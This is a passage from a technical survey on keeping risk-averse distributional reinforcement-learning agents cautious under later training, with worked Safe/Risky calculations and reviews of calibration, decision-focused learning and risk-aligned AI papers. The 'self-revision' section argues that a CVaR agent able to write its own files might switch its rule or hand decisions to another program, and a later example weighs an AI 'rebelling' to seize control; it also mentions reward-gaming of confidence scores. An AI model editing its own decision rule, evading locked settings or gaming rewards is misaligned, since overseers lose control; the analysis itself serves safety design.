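Prasad tried three repairs on MinAtar, each with three runs per game. One trained QR-DQN with CVaR at level 0.25 for both action selection and training targets. The agents played well, but the audit still refuted 88% to 98% of their strongest trade-offs and confirmed none. Matching the targets to the cautious rule corrects the assumed continuation policy, but evidently doesn't correct the other errors.

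Another repair was to average the predicted quantiles of five networks, which should help because separate training runs made different errors. The share of refuted trade-offs fell from 95% to 81% in Breakout and from 95% to 57% in Asterix, but only from 100% to 98% in Seaquest. The audit also confirmed eight trade-offs in Breakout. The five networks learned from the same stored experience, so they may have shared some errors that averaging couldn't remove.

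The last was recalibration, which uses known outcomes to convert each predicted gap into a more realistic one. Prasad fitted the best conversion that kept the gaps in order and tested it on new states. In the environments with known gambles, this eliminated the refuted predictions and kept at least 98% of the real trade-offs. On MinAtar, it shrank the strongest gaps to 12–22% of their original size, and the rescaled gaps no longer predicted any real trade-off. Rescaling can correct gaps that are consistently too large, but not predictions that contain no information about which states are risky.

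Prasad also trained a classifier to identify false trade-offs from 13 features of the predicted distributions. It did no better than assuming that larger predicted gaps are more likely to be false. The same kind of network could learn the true distributions when trained on them directly, so the problem isn't what the network can represent.

Like recalibration, the correction from Zhang and colleagues can counteract a general collapse but can't supply missing information about which action is dangerous, because it depends on the quantile level and not on the state or action. In their hardest boat test, it reduced collisions under the mean rule from 21.9% to 16.5% and raised the success rate from 64.8% to 83.2%. But the variation in the results implies that one of IQN's five training runs timed out in about two thirds of its trips, which accounts for part of the difference. The default version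 of the method also uses a different correction, and its printed formula would narrow the network's own predictions instead of widening them. The improvement is therefore not clear evidence that wider predictions made the boat safer.

### Intervals with a guarantee

*Conformal prediction* is a more formal kind of calibration. It measures a model's errors on data kept out of training, then makes the model's prediction intervals wide enough to contain a chosen share of outcomes, such as 90%. *Conformal Prediction Beyond the Horizon* (Gan, Lu and colleagues, 2025) applies this to distributional critics, because intervals taken directly from learned quantiles are not guaranteed to contain the chosen share.

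A difficulty is that nobody observes the full return of an endless task. Gan and colleagues therefore add up k observed rewards and complete the sum with a draw from the critic's own distribution:

r₀ + γr₁ + … + γ^(k−1)r_(k−1) + γᵏG̃

Here G̃ is the draw for the state reached after k steps. The method compares these estimated returns with the critic's predicted means and sets the intervals' width from the typical size of the errors. It samples the calibration data at random to reduce dependence between neighbouring steps, and gives more weight to states similar to those where the engineer wants a prediction. In simulated problems, including the standard Mountain Car task, the intervals contained the true return more reliably than the critic's raw quantiles did.

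The guarantee holds only approximately, for large amounts of data, and it weakens if the critic or the weights are inaccurate. With γ = 0.9 and k = 10, the critic's own draw still counts for 35% of its full value. A larger k reduces the dependence on the critic but requires longer recordings.

Such intervals also don't directly settle which action a cautious agent should take. The simplest version gives every prediction the same margin of error, so choosing the action with the highest lower end is the same as choosing the one with the highest mean. With a margin of 7, for example, predicted means of 4.6 and 4 give lower ends of −2.4 and −3. Versions with variable margins avoid this, but their coverage is still guaranteed only on average over many states. If strong trade-offs occur in 2% of states, the intervals could miss the true return in all of them and still reach 90% coverage overall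 by covering about 92% of the rest.

Prasad did not test conformal methods and notes that they might behave differently. The paper recommends finding the states where the predicted spread would change the decision, then checking those predictions against actual outcomes. This is practical in a simulator that can restart from any state. A real boat can't return to the same position and current thousands of times, so an engineer would need to rely on far fewer trials or a simulator that reproduces the rare events accurately.

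## Does the caution survive later training for expected return?

After an agent has been made cautious, later training may reward only its average return. A direct test would train a distributional agent to act by a risk measure such as CVaR, then train it for expected return, and count the bad outcomes before and after the second stage. No published experiment appears to have done this. *Cautious Reinforcement Learning via Distributional Risk in the Dual Domain* (2020) studies the reverse order, in which an agent first learns from expected returns and then becomes cautious. Over 100 simulated runs, the cautious policy had lower variance than the risk-neutral one and a similar average return.

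Without a direct test, we have to rely mostly on calculation. The worked examples with Safe and Risky below are derived from the standard definitions, not taken from published results. Experiments on related systems show whether similar effects occur in practice.

### What could survive

The *risk setting* survives if the decision rule still applies the same formula at the same level. The rule has no weights, so training can't change it. Only a deliberate edit can, and an engineer can check the setting by reading the code.

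The agent's *choices* survive if it still takes the same actions in the same situations, such as choosing Safe over Risky. A changed choice doesn't always mean the agent is less cautious. If Risky's worst outcome improved from −10 to 5, its CVaR at level 0.2 would be 5.5, and a cautious agent should switch to it.

The agent's *record* survives if bad outcomes stay as rare and as mild as before. The record can get worse even if the setting and the choices stay the same. For example, Safe might start returning −20 one time in ten, and an agent whose critic hadn't learned this would keep choosing it. Operators care most about the record, but it is the hardest of the three to measure. A disaster that happens once in 1,000 episodes on average has a 37% chance of not appearing in a test of 1,000 episodes.

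How later training affects the choices and the record depends on whether it retrains the whole return distribution, trains only the mean, adjusts the critic through the decision rule, or trains a separate actor.

### Retraining the whole distribution

Suppose the engineer continues distributional training with mean-greedy targets, while the cautious rule still chooses the agent's actions. (In the IQN of Dabney and colleagues, the same rule chooses both the agent's actions and the actions used in the targets, so the engineer would first have to separate the two.) The critic still learns about the bad outcomes, so the agent still takes Safe at the last decision of an episode.

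Earlier decisions can change because the critic gradually comes to predict a risk-neutral future. In the exit example, the agent now exits instead of going on, and in the version with a prize of 100, it goes on instead of exiting. The agent can therefore become more or less cautious while its risk setting stays the same.

The change can take a while to show. Suppose that exiting returns 3, and that the critic has ten quantiles, at levels 0.05, 0.15 and so on up to 0.95, which all predict 4 for continuing. When Risky's distribution becomes the target, a tenth of the targets lie below 4. The lowest quantile is therefore pushed by 0.05 − 0.1 = −0.05, and the next one by 0.15 − 0.1 = +0.05. CVaR at level 0.2 is the average of these two quantiles, so at first it doesn't move. With a learning rate of 0.5, the second quantile stops at 6 after 80 updates, and the CVaR starts to fall. It drops below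 the exit value of 3 only after 160 updates, so a test after 100 would show the same choices as before. The CVaR reaches −2 after 560 updates.

By the end of this training, the system is set up like the simulated boat of Lin and colleagues. That boat collided more often at its most cautious levels, so a caution setting that survives training doesn't guarantee good performance.

The result also depends on how the agent acts while it retrains. If it acts by the mean, it gathers more examples of Risky's bad outcomes, but it rarely visits situations that only a cautious agent would reach. *What model does MuZero learn?* (2023) found that the model MuZero learns and plans with generally could not evaluate policies accurately, especially those that differed more from the policy that had collected the data. A critic trained only on risk-neutral experience may be similarly inaccurate when the agent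 applies a cautious rule to it.

### Training only the mean

An engineer could also drop the quantile loss and train only the critic's average prediction. Let the critic be a table with N quantile values for each action, let m be their average, and let the loss be ½(y − m)², where y is the target. Gradient descent then changes every quantile by the same amount:

learning rate × (y − m) / N

The whole distribution moves up or down together and keeps its old spread. If the environment hasn't changed, this does no harm.

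Suppose Risky's outcomes change to one of −20, eight of 7.25 and one of 8. The mean is still 4.6, so the critic's predictions don't change, apart from random fluctuations. The critic still gives a CVaR of −2 at level 0.2, but the true value is (−20 + 7.25) / 2 = −6.375. The agent would still choose Safe, so a test with these two actions wouldn't reveal the error. But if the alternative were a sure −4, the agent would wrongly choose Risky.

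Improving the common outcomes can remove the caution even in the original choice. Suppose Risky's outcomes become one −20, eight 14s and one 18, which gives a mean of 11. Training raises every predicted quantile by 6.4, so the predicted CVaR rises from −2 to 4.4 and the agent takes Risky instead of Safe. Risky's true CVaR, however, has fallen to −3.

In a neural network, the quantiles share weights, so training the mean can also change the spread. Suppose the network computes Risky's quantiles as −10f, 6f and 8f, where f is a shared feature that currently equals 1. If the target for the mean doubles to 9.2, training can reach it by doubling f, which lowers the CVaR from −2 to −4, or by adding 4.6 to every quantile, which raises the CVaR to 2.6. Both solutions have the same mean and therefore the same loss. Which one the network approaches depends on its structure, not on the actual risk.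 Prasad found that predicted spreads are often wrong even while the quantile loss is training them, and training only the mean does nothing to correct them.

### Training through the decision rule

Another option is to treat the critic and the rule as one system, and to adjust the critic so that the actions the rule selects earn a higher average return. A rule that always takes the highest score gives training nothing to work with, because a tiny change in a prediction usually doesn't change the action. The engineer therefore has to soften the rule, for example with a softmax that takes Risky with probability

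π = 1 / (1 + e^((S_safe − S_risky)/T))

Here S_safe and S_risky are the two CVaR scores, and T is a temperature that sets how random the choice is. The average return is 4 + 0.6π. Its gradient on the i-th quantile of Risky is

(4.6 − 4) × π(1 − π) × wᵢ / T

where wᵢ is that quantile's weight in the score. With ten quantiles and level 0.2, the two lowest quantiles have a weight of 0.5 each and the others have none. Expected-return training therefore raises Risky's two lowest quantiles and leaves the rest alone. The same calculation for Safe has the opposite sign, so training lowers Safe's two lowest quantiles by equal amounts.

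With T = 2, the agent initially takes Risky 4.7% of the time. Once each of the four quantiles has moved by 3, Risky's two lowest are −7 and 9, and Safe's are both 1. Both actions now score 1, so the agent takes Risky half the time. The quantiles no longer describe the actions' returns, because Risky never returns 9 and Safe never returns 1. With further training, the agent takes Risky more and more often.

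The rule still computes CVaR at level 0.2, so the risk setting is unchanged. But the agent now makes the same choices as a risk-neutral agent would, and it will have the same record of bad outcomes.

A sharper rule only delays this. The table uses a learning rate of 1 and the exact gradient:

| Temperature | Risky at the start | Steps until Risky reaches 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.7% | about 170 |
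| 1 | 0.25% | about 690 |
| 0.5 | 0.0006% | about 68,000 |

Researchers call this kind of training decision-focused learning because it scores predictions by the decisions they lead to. In *Decision-Focused Learning*, Mandi, Bucarey and colleagues (2021) observe that it amounts to learning to rank the options. If the objective is average return, the right ranking puts Risky first, and any predictions that produce this ranking are equally good.

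### Keeping the quantile loss

The engineer can counteract this by continuing to train the critic on the quantile loss, with weight λ relative to the average return. While Risky's lowest quantile is between −10 and 6, a tenth of the outcomes lie below it, and the quantile loss pushes it down with strength 0.05λ. At T = 2, the return gradient initially pushes it up with strength 0.0068. The prediction therefore stays at −10 if λ is above about 0.14.

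With λ = 0.1, the lowest quantile starts to rise, which makes Risky more likely. This pushes the quantile up harder, and the agent ends up taking Risky about 97% of the time. The required λ also depends on where training starts. The return gradient is strongest when the two scores are equal, so if some other error had already made them equal, λ would have to be above 0.75.

These thresholds assume that every update includes outcomes of both actions. If the quantile loss uses only the agent's current experience, Risky appears in 4.7% of the data at the start, and λ has to be above about 2.9. Replaying old experience avoids this problem. *FAITH* (2026), a method for safe control of complex robots, stores earlier unsafe and nearly unsafe experience so that its safety critic doesn't forget it as the robot's behaviour changes.

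The closest experiment comes from investment. Chenreddy and Delage (2024), in *End-to-end Conditional Robust Optimization*, trained a network to predict a region that should contain the next returns of several assets 90% of the time. A fixed cautious rule then picked the portfolio with the best worst case inside that region. They compared ordinary prediction training with training through the rule, both with and without an extra loss for missing the 90% target. One test used two simulated assets, with 600 training observations and 1,000 test observations in each of ten simulations:

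| What the training aimed for | Average cost in the worst tenth | Returns inside the region |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate regions (three methods) | 1.58 to 1.69 | 85% to 91% |
| Good decisions only | 1.03 | 23% |
| Good decisions and accurate regions | 1.08 | 92% |

Training for decisions alone reduced the cost but made the regions unreliable as predictions. Adding the extra loss corrected this, and the increase in cost from 1.03 to 1.08 was well within the experiment's margin of error. The same happened with American share prices. Regions trained only for decisions contained 28–32% of returns when the target was 90% and 22–26% when it was 70%, so their coverage barely changed with the target. With the extra loss, they contained 88–93% at the 90% target.

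However, the objective in this experiment was CVaR, not the average, so the decisions remained cautious even when the predictions became meaningless. The experiment confirms that training through a rule can ruin the predictions, but it doesn't show that such training removes caution. Chenreddy and Delage's risk measure includes the mean as a special case, so repeating the experiment with the mean would require only a fairly small change.

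The weight of the prediction loss is hard to choose in practice. *Prediction Loss Guided Decision-Focused Learning* (2025) criticises fixed weights because they can't adjust the balance as training progresses. It instead adds gradients from the prediction loss to each decision update. This method made better decisions than the methods it was compared with on three optimisation tasks.

Language models show a similar effect in the confidence they state. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) reports that ordinary reward training, which checks only whether answers are correct, makes a model's confidence less reliable. The researchers added a Brier score, the squared difference between the stated confidence and the result (1 if correct, 0 if wrong). This improved the confidence estimates and kept the answers accurate. The Brier score plays the same role as the quantile loss because its average is lowest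 when the stated confidence equals the true probability.

The proof in *Beyond Binary Rewards* requires the score in such a combined reward to be bounded. To see why, suppose a model gets a question right half the time and states 50% confidence. With a reward of 1 for a correct answer minus the Brier score, it earns 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25 on average. With a logarithmic penalty, which has no upper limit, it earns 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19, so it could do better by giving a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence, which earns 0. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) found related gaming on practical datasets with rewards whose bonus for a correct answer can vary with the stated confidence.

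### Constraints that reward can't outweigh

An engineer can also make accurate prediction a hard constraint. *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Robust MPC* (Zanon and Gros, 2019) does this with model predictive control, which plans several steps ahead, carries out the first step and then plans again. The controller is cautious because each plan must respect the safety limits under every disturbance in a predicted set. Reinforcement learning then tunes the controller to reduce its expected cost, and may also change the shape of the set.

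Without another constraint, training could lower the cost by shrinking the set until the controller ignored real dangers. Zanon and Gros therefore accept an update only if the set still contains every disturbance observed so far, and they enlarge the set immediately when a new disturbance falls outside it. A similar constraint on Risky would keep its lowest predicted quantile at −10 or below once a −10 had occurred, however much raising it would increase the agent's average return.

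They prove that the probability of ever breaking a safety limit is no higher than the probability that the data have missed a possible disturbance. They note that finite data can't reduce the latter probability to zero without further assumptions. The constraint therefore preserves what the system has learned about danger, but it doesn't protect against disturbances missing from the data.

*Mission-Aligned Learning-Informed Control of Autonomous Systems* (2025) describes this approach as a hard separation between learning for safety and learning for performance. It also warns that a series of policies may be unsafe even if each one is safe on its own. This matters for an agent that keeps learning while it operates, because every update replaces its policy.

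*End-to-End Conformal Calibration for Optimization Under Uncertainty* (2024) includes the correction in training. It resizes the predicted region to reach the chosen coverage and passes gradients through both the resizing and the cautious decision. Training can therefore reshape the region to improve decisions, while the resizing limits the loss of coverage. As with other conformal methods, the coverage holds only on average over all situations.

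### Training behind a fixed selection step

Training through a rule does less damage if the training can't change the scores the rule uses. A common example is *best-of-n* sampling, in which a separate verifier picks the best of n answers from a language model. If later training changes the language model but not the verifier, the verifier acts like a frozen critic.

Suppose a model proposes Risky with probability p and Safe otherwise, and a frozen critic with a CVaR rule selects one of n proposals. It selects Risky only if all n proposals are Risky, so the average return is

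4 + 0.6pⁿ

and its gradient with respect to p is 0.6npⁿ⁻¹. At p = 0.5, the gradient is 0.6 for a single proposal but less than a hundred-millionth for 32 proposals. With 32 proposals, expected-return training therefore hardly pushes the model towards Risky as long as it proposes Safe reasonably often. At p = 0.9, however, the gradient is 0.73, which is stronger than with no selection at all.

The later training may instead ignore the selection step and reward each proposal separately. The gradient is then 0.6 at every p, and the model steadily loses variety. The chance that at least one of 32 proposals is Safe is still 97% at p = 0.9, but only 28% at p = 0.99. The rate of bad outcomes can therefore look stable for much of training and then rise quickly.

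Chow, Tennenholtz and colleagues (2024), in *Inference-Aware Fine-Tuning for Best-of-N Sampling in Large Language Models*, compared ordinary reward training with training through the selection step. They used Gemma 2B, a small Google model, on the MATH benchmark of mathematics problems and the HumanEval benchmark of programming tasks. The last column combines results from different versions of their method:

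| Measure | Before | Ordinary reward training | Training through selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, answer selected from 32 | 26.8% | poor | 30.8% |
| MATH, single answer | 22% | – | 26% |
| MATH, at least one of 32 correct | 60.0% | slightly lower than before | 67.0% |
| HumanEval, at least one of 16 correct | 61.6% | 59.8% | 67.1% |

The drop from 61.6% to 59.8% fits the calculation, since training on single answers should make the answers less varied. But it amounts to only about three of HumanEval's 164 tasks, so it is weak evidence. Chow and colleagues also found it critical to train with the same verifier that later selects the answers. Versions trained on the true reward improved the selected answers much less.

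These experiments show that training can adapt a model's weights to a fixed selection step. They don't measure caution, because the verifier checks answers for correctness, not risk.

A model that has adapted to a selection step may do worse without it. Barakat, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training*, study training that counts a problem as solved if any of k answers is correct. If the model solves a problem with probability p per attempt, this objective multiplies the problem's ordinary gradient by

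k(1 − p)^(k−1)

With k = 10, the factor is 3.9 for a problem the model solves 10% of the time, and about a hundred-millionth for one it solves 90% of the time. For any single problem, training for one answer and training for k answers change the weights in the same direction. But all problems share the same weights, so progress on hard problems can undo progress on easy ones. Barakat and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a training step raises the success rate with k answers but lowers it with one. In an experiment by Chow and colleagues, however, single-answer accuracy rose.

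A cautious system could develop a similar dependence. If the selection step discards nearly all risky proposals, training barely penalizes the model for making them. The whole system may then have a good record, although the model would be dangerous without the selection step.

Robots with *safety filters*, which replace a policy's unsafe actions, have a similar design. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) cites reports that a policy unaware of the filter may keep attempting unsafe actions. It proves that a system trained with a filter can still reach the best performance the safety constraint allows. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) uses the same filter in training and deployment, and the robot policies learn strategies that avoid unnecessary corrections.

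In *FAITH*, the task policy trains only for return, with no safety term in its reward, while a separate process trains the safety critic and the filter on stored experience. The policy adapts to the filter's corrections, but the task reward never directly adjusts the safety critic's weights. Of the designs here, this comes closest to caution that can withstand expected-return training. However, the protection is only as good as the critic's predictions, and the filter blocks actions the critic predicts are unsafe rather than applying a risk measure such as CVaR to the return.

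### Copying the choices into an actor

Selecting from many answers is slow, so engineers sometimes train a model to imitate the selected answers directly, which is called *distillation*. *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (2026) contrasts this with keeping the selection step and training the model for it. An engineer could likewise train an actor to copy the choices of a cautious distributional agent, then discard the critic and the rule. The actor would need less compute to run, but it would have no risk setting, and its caution would be stored in ordinary weights that reward training can change.

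Suppose the copy initially chooses Risky with probability p = 1%, and later training adjusts the log-odds of that choice, as is usual for a softmax actor. The gradient of the average return with respect to the log-odds is 0.6p(1 − p). With a learning rate of 1, the copy reaches 50% Risky after about 180 steps, or about 1,700 if it starts at 0.1%. A copy that chooses Risky less often at the start therefore loses its caution more slowly, but nothing in the objective preserves that caution.

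The penalty that keeps a language model close to its original version can limit this loss. If β is its strength, the best policy for the combined objective satisfies

new odds of Risky = old odds × e^(0.6/β)

With β = 1, a 1% chance of taking Risky rises only to 1.8%. With β = 0.1, it rises to 80%. The protection also weakens as Risky's average advantage grows. If that advantage were 6 instead of 0.6, the chance would rise to 80% even with β = 1. Repeated training also weakens the protection if each round's penalty is measured from the latest model. With β = 1 and an advantage of 0.6, eight rounds would raise the chance from 1% to 55%.

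If an engineer switched a cautious actor's loss to the mean return, the actor would start to lose its caution even if its distributional critic still predicted every bad outcome correctly. In *Every minute counts*, the risk-averse and risk-neutral wind-farm controllers differ only in the actor's loss. *What Makes Value Learning Efficient in Residual Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) tests distributional critics in the risk-neutral setup, where the critic learns the complete return distribution and the actor learns only from its mean.

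*Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* gives an example of distilled caution in language models. The teacher is a frozen copy of the model with a description of a risk-averse character in its prompt. The student answers without that prompt, and training moves its word probabilities towards the teacher's. The Gemma students nearly matched their teachers, but the Qwen students improved much less, so some caution can be lost in the copying. Caution that carries over to new kinds of question could still disappear under later reward training.

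A model that takes the risk level as an input can lose its caution without the operator noticing. In the language model of Liu and colleagues, the part that translates the level into weight changes is trained, so later training can alter what each level means. If that training rewarded the average at every level, the objective would be the same for 0.1 and 0.9 and would not preserve the difference between them. An operator could still enter 0.1, but the model might respond as it does to 0.9. To detect this, an engineer could sample many answers to the same prompts at both levels, before and after the later training, and check whether the worst fifth of answers still differs between the levels.

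## Could the decision rule itself be changed?

Training can't alter a rule that has no weights, but a developer can edit it, and so could an agent with access to its own code. How well the rule is protected depends on who can edit it and whether they have a reason to.

### Changes by developers

A single number may control how cautious the agent is. Anyone with access to the settings can turn a CVaR rule into a mean rule in seconds by changing η from 0.2 to 1. Relaxing the setting is sometimes clearly right, as with the simulated boat, which did far worse at level 0.25 than at level 1. The decision is harder when the caution works as intended, because every performance report shows that choosing Safe gives up 0.6 per decision on average, but none shows the losses it prevents.

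A developer can also remove caution by accident. Many settings come from an automatic search that tries a range of values and keeps the one with the best score. If the score is average return, a search over η for Safe and Risky gets an average of 4 at every level below 0.8 and 4.6 at every level above it, so it keeps a level above 0.8. The search then optimizes the decision rule for expected return, as expected-return training does with the weights. To avoid this, the developer has to score the settings by their bad outcomes.

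It isn't obvious who should choose the setting. Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán (2024) describe two models in *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems*. In one, the AI acts as a proxy for its user and should copy the user's attitude to risk. In the other, the AI is an off-the-shelf tool, and its developers should set or tightly limit its risk attitude. They also point out that reckless systems expose their developers to legal, reputational and moral liability, which creates pressure towards caution.

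An advantage of an explicit setting is that other people can check it. If a system logs the formula, the level and the predicted quantiles at every decision, an auditor can recompute each choice and see which ones would have changed at another level. The company can also require a second person to approve any change to the setting. By contrast, if an actor's chance of taking Risky drifts from 1% to 5%, no setting changes, and a tester would have to sample the same choice about a hundred times to notice.

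The auditor needs the formula as well as the logged number, because a positive Wang setting is cautious in some papers but not in others. Even if the logged setting is correct, the predicted quantiles may be wrong.

### Two hundred rounds of Safe and Risky

An agent that chooses by CVaR at every step could have its own reason to change the rule. Suppose it uses CVaR at level 0.2 and faces the choice between Safe and Risky 200 times, with independent outcomes and no discounting. Its critic correctly predicts that it will keep using this rule.

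Choosing Safe in all 200 rounds guarantees a total of 800. Choosing Risky in the first round and Safe in the other 199 has a CVaR of −2 + 796 = 794. The agent therefore chooses Safe in the first round, and the same comparison leads it to choose Safe in every later round.

Taking Risky every time would return 920 on average. The variance of Risky is 24.04, so the standard deviation of the total is √(200 × 24.04), or about 69.3. The worst fifth of a normal distribution averages 1.4 standard deviations below the mean, which gives

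CVaR ≈ 920 − 1.4 × 69.3 ≈ 823

So the agent's risk measure ranks Risky above Safe when applied to the whole series, even though the agent rejects Risky in all 200 rounds when it applies the measure step by step. Over n rounds, Risky's mean advantage is 0.6n, while the deduction for risk is about 6.9√n. By this approximation, Risky overtakes Safe after about 131 rounds. An endless series with a discount factor of 0.99 gives much the same result as 200 undiscounted rounds, but at 0.98 Safe stays ahead.

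The result depends heavily on the rounds being independent. If a single random draw decided all 200 rounds, always taking Risky would have a CVaR of 200 × (−2) = −400, and the agent's caution would be justified.

### From inconsistency to self-revision

The argument that such an agent would rewrite its own rule goes as follows:

1. If the agent keeps its rule, it will take Safe every time and collect 800.
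2. If it switches to the mean rule, it will take Risky every time, with a CVaR of about 823.
3. Switching is one of the actions it considers.
4. Its critic predicts the results of both keeping and switching correctly.
5. It scores each action by the CVaR of the whole remaining return.
6. It therefore switches.

The first two steps are arithmetic, so the argument turns on the next three.

Step 3 is false for most systems built with distributional critics. A boat's actions, for example, change its speed and direction but not its software. Step 3 could be true for a software agent that can write to its own files. Locking the settings file might not keep the decision rule in force, because the agent could hand the 200 rounds to another program that chooses by the mean.

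Step 4 requires the critic to predict returns under a different rule, which an ordinary critic can't do because it predicts returns under only one continuation policy. The critic of Choi and colleagues comes closer because it takes the risk level as an input. An agent could use it to predict its returns at levels 0.2 and 1, then compare the CVaR at 0.2 of the two predictions. But the difference here is only 23 in about 800, so a 3% error in the predicted tail could hide a real reason to switch or create a false one. Prasad's audit found much larger errors in some games.

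Step 5 depends on which kind of CVaR the agent uses. It holds for the usual stepwise rule, because that rule scores the current action by the entire return that follows, and switching is a single action that determines all later choices. An agent using dynamic CVaR would value the risky policy at −2 per round, or −400 in total, and keep its rule. An agent whose episodes end after each round would also keep its rule, because its critic never predicts the total return across rounds.

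Even when all the steps hold, the agent has no reason to give up caution in every choice. Suppose the 200 rounds precede one last choice between a sure 0 and a gamble that loses 1,000 with probability 0.1 and otherwise wins 200. The gamble's mean is 80, so an agent using the mean rule would take it. The CVaR of the whole series would then be about 461, far below the 800 from never switching. An agent that foresaw this would switch to the mean rule for the small gambles only.

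### Can the agent keep both its caution and its rule?

*On The Independence Axiom*, a 2026 forum post, discusses a 1988 result by Peter Hammond. Hammond showed that if an agent always carries out its plans and at each point considers only what can still happen, its preferences must satisfy the independence axiom. CVaR violates this axiom, so an agent that uses CVaR must sometimes either abandon its plans or consider more than what can still happen.

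*Resolute choice* gives up the second. The agent picks the best plan for the whole sequence at the start and carries it out without reconsidering. A resolute CVaR agent choosing between the two fixed policies takes Risky 200 times, so it has no reason to edit its formula. But even without an edit, it is no longer cautious in the individual rounds. Lim and Malik's running threshold is one way to build a similar agent, which can do better by adjusting its choices to what it has already collected.

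In a comment on the post, Thornley raises an objection he credits to the philosopher Johan Gustafsson. Before the last round, the agent's CVaR of the remaining return is 4 for Safe and −2 for Risky, so it prefers Safe. If it takes Risky because of its plan, it acts against that preference, unless the preference has changed to fit the plan, in which case the original preference is left undefended. The post's author replies that the preference was always about the whole trajectory, so nothing has changed. This reply works for an agent designed from the start to evaluate whole trajectories, but not for one that scores only the remaining return.

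*Sophisticated choice* instead has the agent predict its own later choices and do the best it can given those. The agent in the 200-round example already does this, which is why it ends up with 800. After criticism from Thornley, the post's author conceded that such agents can end up with a worse plan than another available to them. By its own measure, the agent in the example should be willing to give up as much as about 23 at the start to bind itself to Risky, so sophisticated choice gives it a reason to revise its rule.

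An agent can also become less cautious without any change to its decision rule, because the other risks it faces affect how a gamble changes its CVaR. Suppose the rest of the agent's return is independent of the current choice and roughly normal, with a standard deviation above about 28. Taking Risky then adds 0.6 to the mean and so little to the total spread that an agent maximising CVaR at 0.2 chooses it, even if it faces the choice only once.

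### The case for rank-dependent preferences

CVaR belongs to a family of preferences that some philosophers consider fully rational. Lara Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility starts with the utility of the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, weighted by r(p), where p is the probability of doing at least that well. CVaR at 0.2 is the case where utility equals the return and r(p) is 0 up to p = 0.8, then rises linearly to 1. For Risky, this gives −10 + 16 × 0.5 = −2, as before.

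Briggs (2015), reviewing Buchak's book *Risk and Rationality*, explains that Buchak's theory is meant as an account of ideal rationality, not a description of how people choose. In *Revisiting Risk and Rationality*, Buchak maintains that agents who follow the theory are rational and that expected utility theory can't capture their preferences. On this view, violating the independence axiom does not by itself give an agent a reason to change.

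Thoma (2019) develops the repeated-gamble problem in *Risk aversion and the long run*. She argues that if rational agents judge extended courses of action, Buchak's theory recommends nearly the same choices as expected utility theory, so it isn't a real alternative. Thoma and Weisberg (2019), in *No escape from Allais*, add that the theory applies only to "grand world" decisions, which are choices described with everything else that matters to the agent. If so, scoring one round of Safe and Risky by itself would misuse the measure, and the agent should have evaluated all 200 rounds together from the start.

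Wilkinson, in *Can risk aversion survive the long run?*, proves part of Thoma's claim but also limits it. If one option has a higher mean and r is continuous, the agent will prefer repeating that option once there are enough rounds, but the number required can be more than any agent will ever face. In his example, one option cures one person of blindness for certain, and the other has a 1% chance of curing 101 people. With r(p) = p², he puts the required number of repetitions at 11. That can't be right, because after 11 tries the gamble still has a 90% chance of having cured nobody. Buchak's formula gives about 320,000, which strengthens Wilkinson's point.

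Wilkinson also shows that for any fixed number of other gambles, the agent remains cautious about some choice with high enough stakes. He argues that the theory need only differ from risk-neutral choice in the most important cases to be a genuine alternative. For an AI system, this would mean that the repeated-gamble argument weakens the case for caution about small, frequent risks much more than the case for caution about a single enormous one.

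### Exponential utility over wealth

Thornley and MacAskill prefer a form of caution that avoids the conflict altogether. In their Forethought paper of June 2026, they recommend *constant absolute risk aversion* (CARA), which is exponential utility applied to wealth:

u(w) = 1 − e^(−αw)

Here w is what the AI owns plus the present value of its future payments, and α sets how cautious the AI is. "Constant" means that the AI accepts the same gambles however rich it is, so it doesn't become bolder as its payments accumulate.

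One of their reasons is that CARA satisfies the axioms of expected utility theory, which protects an agent from *money pumps*, in which it ends up paying for something it could have kept for free. The repeated-gamble argument also doesn't apply to CARA, an exception that Wilkinson confirms. When rounds are independent, the averages of the exponentials multiply, so the certainty equivalents add. At a strength of 0.1, Risky is worth 2.8 per round. Over 200 rounds it is worth 560, compared with 800 for Safe, and Safe stays ahead for any number of rounds. The agent has no reason to switch to the mean rule, because the result would be worse by its own utility function.

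This removes one motive for self-revision, but it doesn't stop a developer from changing α. Thornley and MacAskill acknowledge that real AIs can only approximate CARA, and that an approximation might be open to the usual arguments. They expect this to matter little, since an AI couldn't fix its computational limits by changing its preferences.

With α = 0.01 per dollar, an AI would choose a 51% chance of $394 over a 50% chance of controlling the universe. No prize can have a utility above 1, so beyond a few hundred dollars the probability of winning matters far more than the amount. Thornley and MacAskill grant that such preferences seem unwise by human standards, but the preferences make their proposal affordable, because at a discount rate of 10% a year, $394 is equivalent to about 10 cents a day paid indefinitely.

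A distributional critic could supply the numbers for such a choice if it predicted wealth instead of reward. The rule would convert each predicted quantile into utility and average the results:

score = (1/K) Σ (1 − e^(−αq(τᵢ)))

where q(τᵢ) is the predicted wealth at the i-th of K levels. An engineer could change α without retraining, though the critic would still assume the old continuation policy.

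In the example, cooperating gives $394 at levels above 0.49 and nothing below, while rebelling gives the huge prize at levels above 0.5. The exact scores are 0.50008 for cooperating and 0.5 for rebelling, so the AI should cooperate. But IQN evaluates all actions at the same 32 random levels, and there is a 72% chance that none of them falls between 0.49 and 0.5. When that happens, the rule would usually pick rebellion, and a bigger payment wouldn't help. With 32 evenly spaced levels, none would ever fall in that range. A hundred evenly spaced levels would put one there, at 0.495, but the critic would still have to place the two jumps correctly to within one percentage point. Making payment more credible is a better safeguard, because 32 random levels would almost always be enough if the AI thought payment was 90% likely.

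Large losses are harder to handle, because exponential utility has no lower limit. Thornley and MacAskill imagine an AI with the same utility curve over the number of blue paperclips minus the number of red ones. It would give up a near-certainty of any number of blue paperclips to avoid a one-in-100-million chance of 2,000 red ones. Its choice would depend on a probability that a critic can't learn from ordinary experience.

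### Caution about wealth and caution about reward

Reward is the score that drives training, while wealth is money or computing power that the AI could spend on its own goals. An AI can be cautious about one without being cautious about the other. Thornley and MacAskill compare this to a hedge fund, where traders are careful with their own money but their bonuses encourage them to take risks with the fund's.

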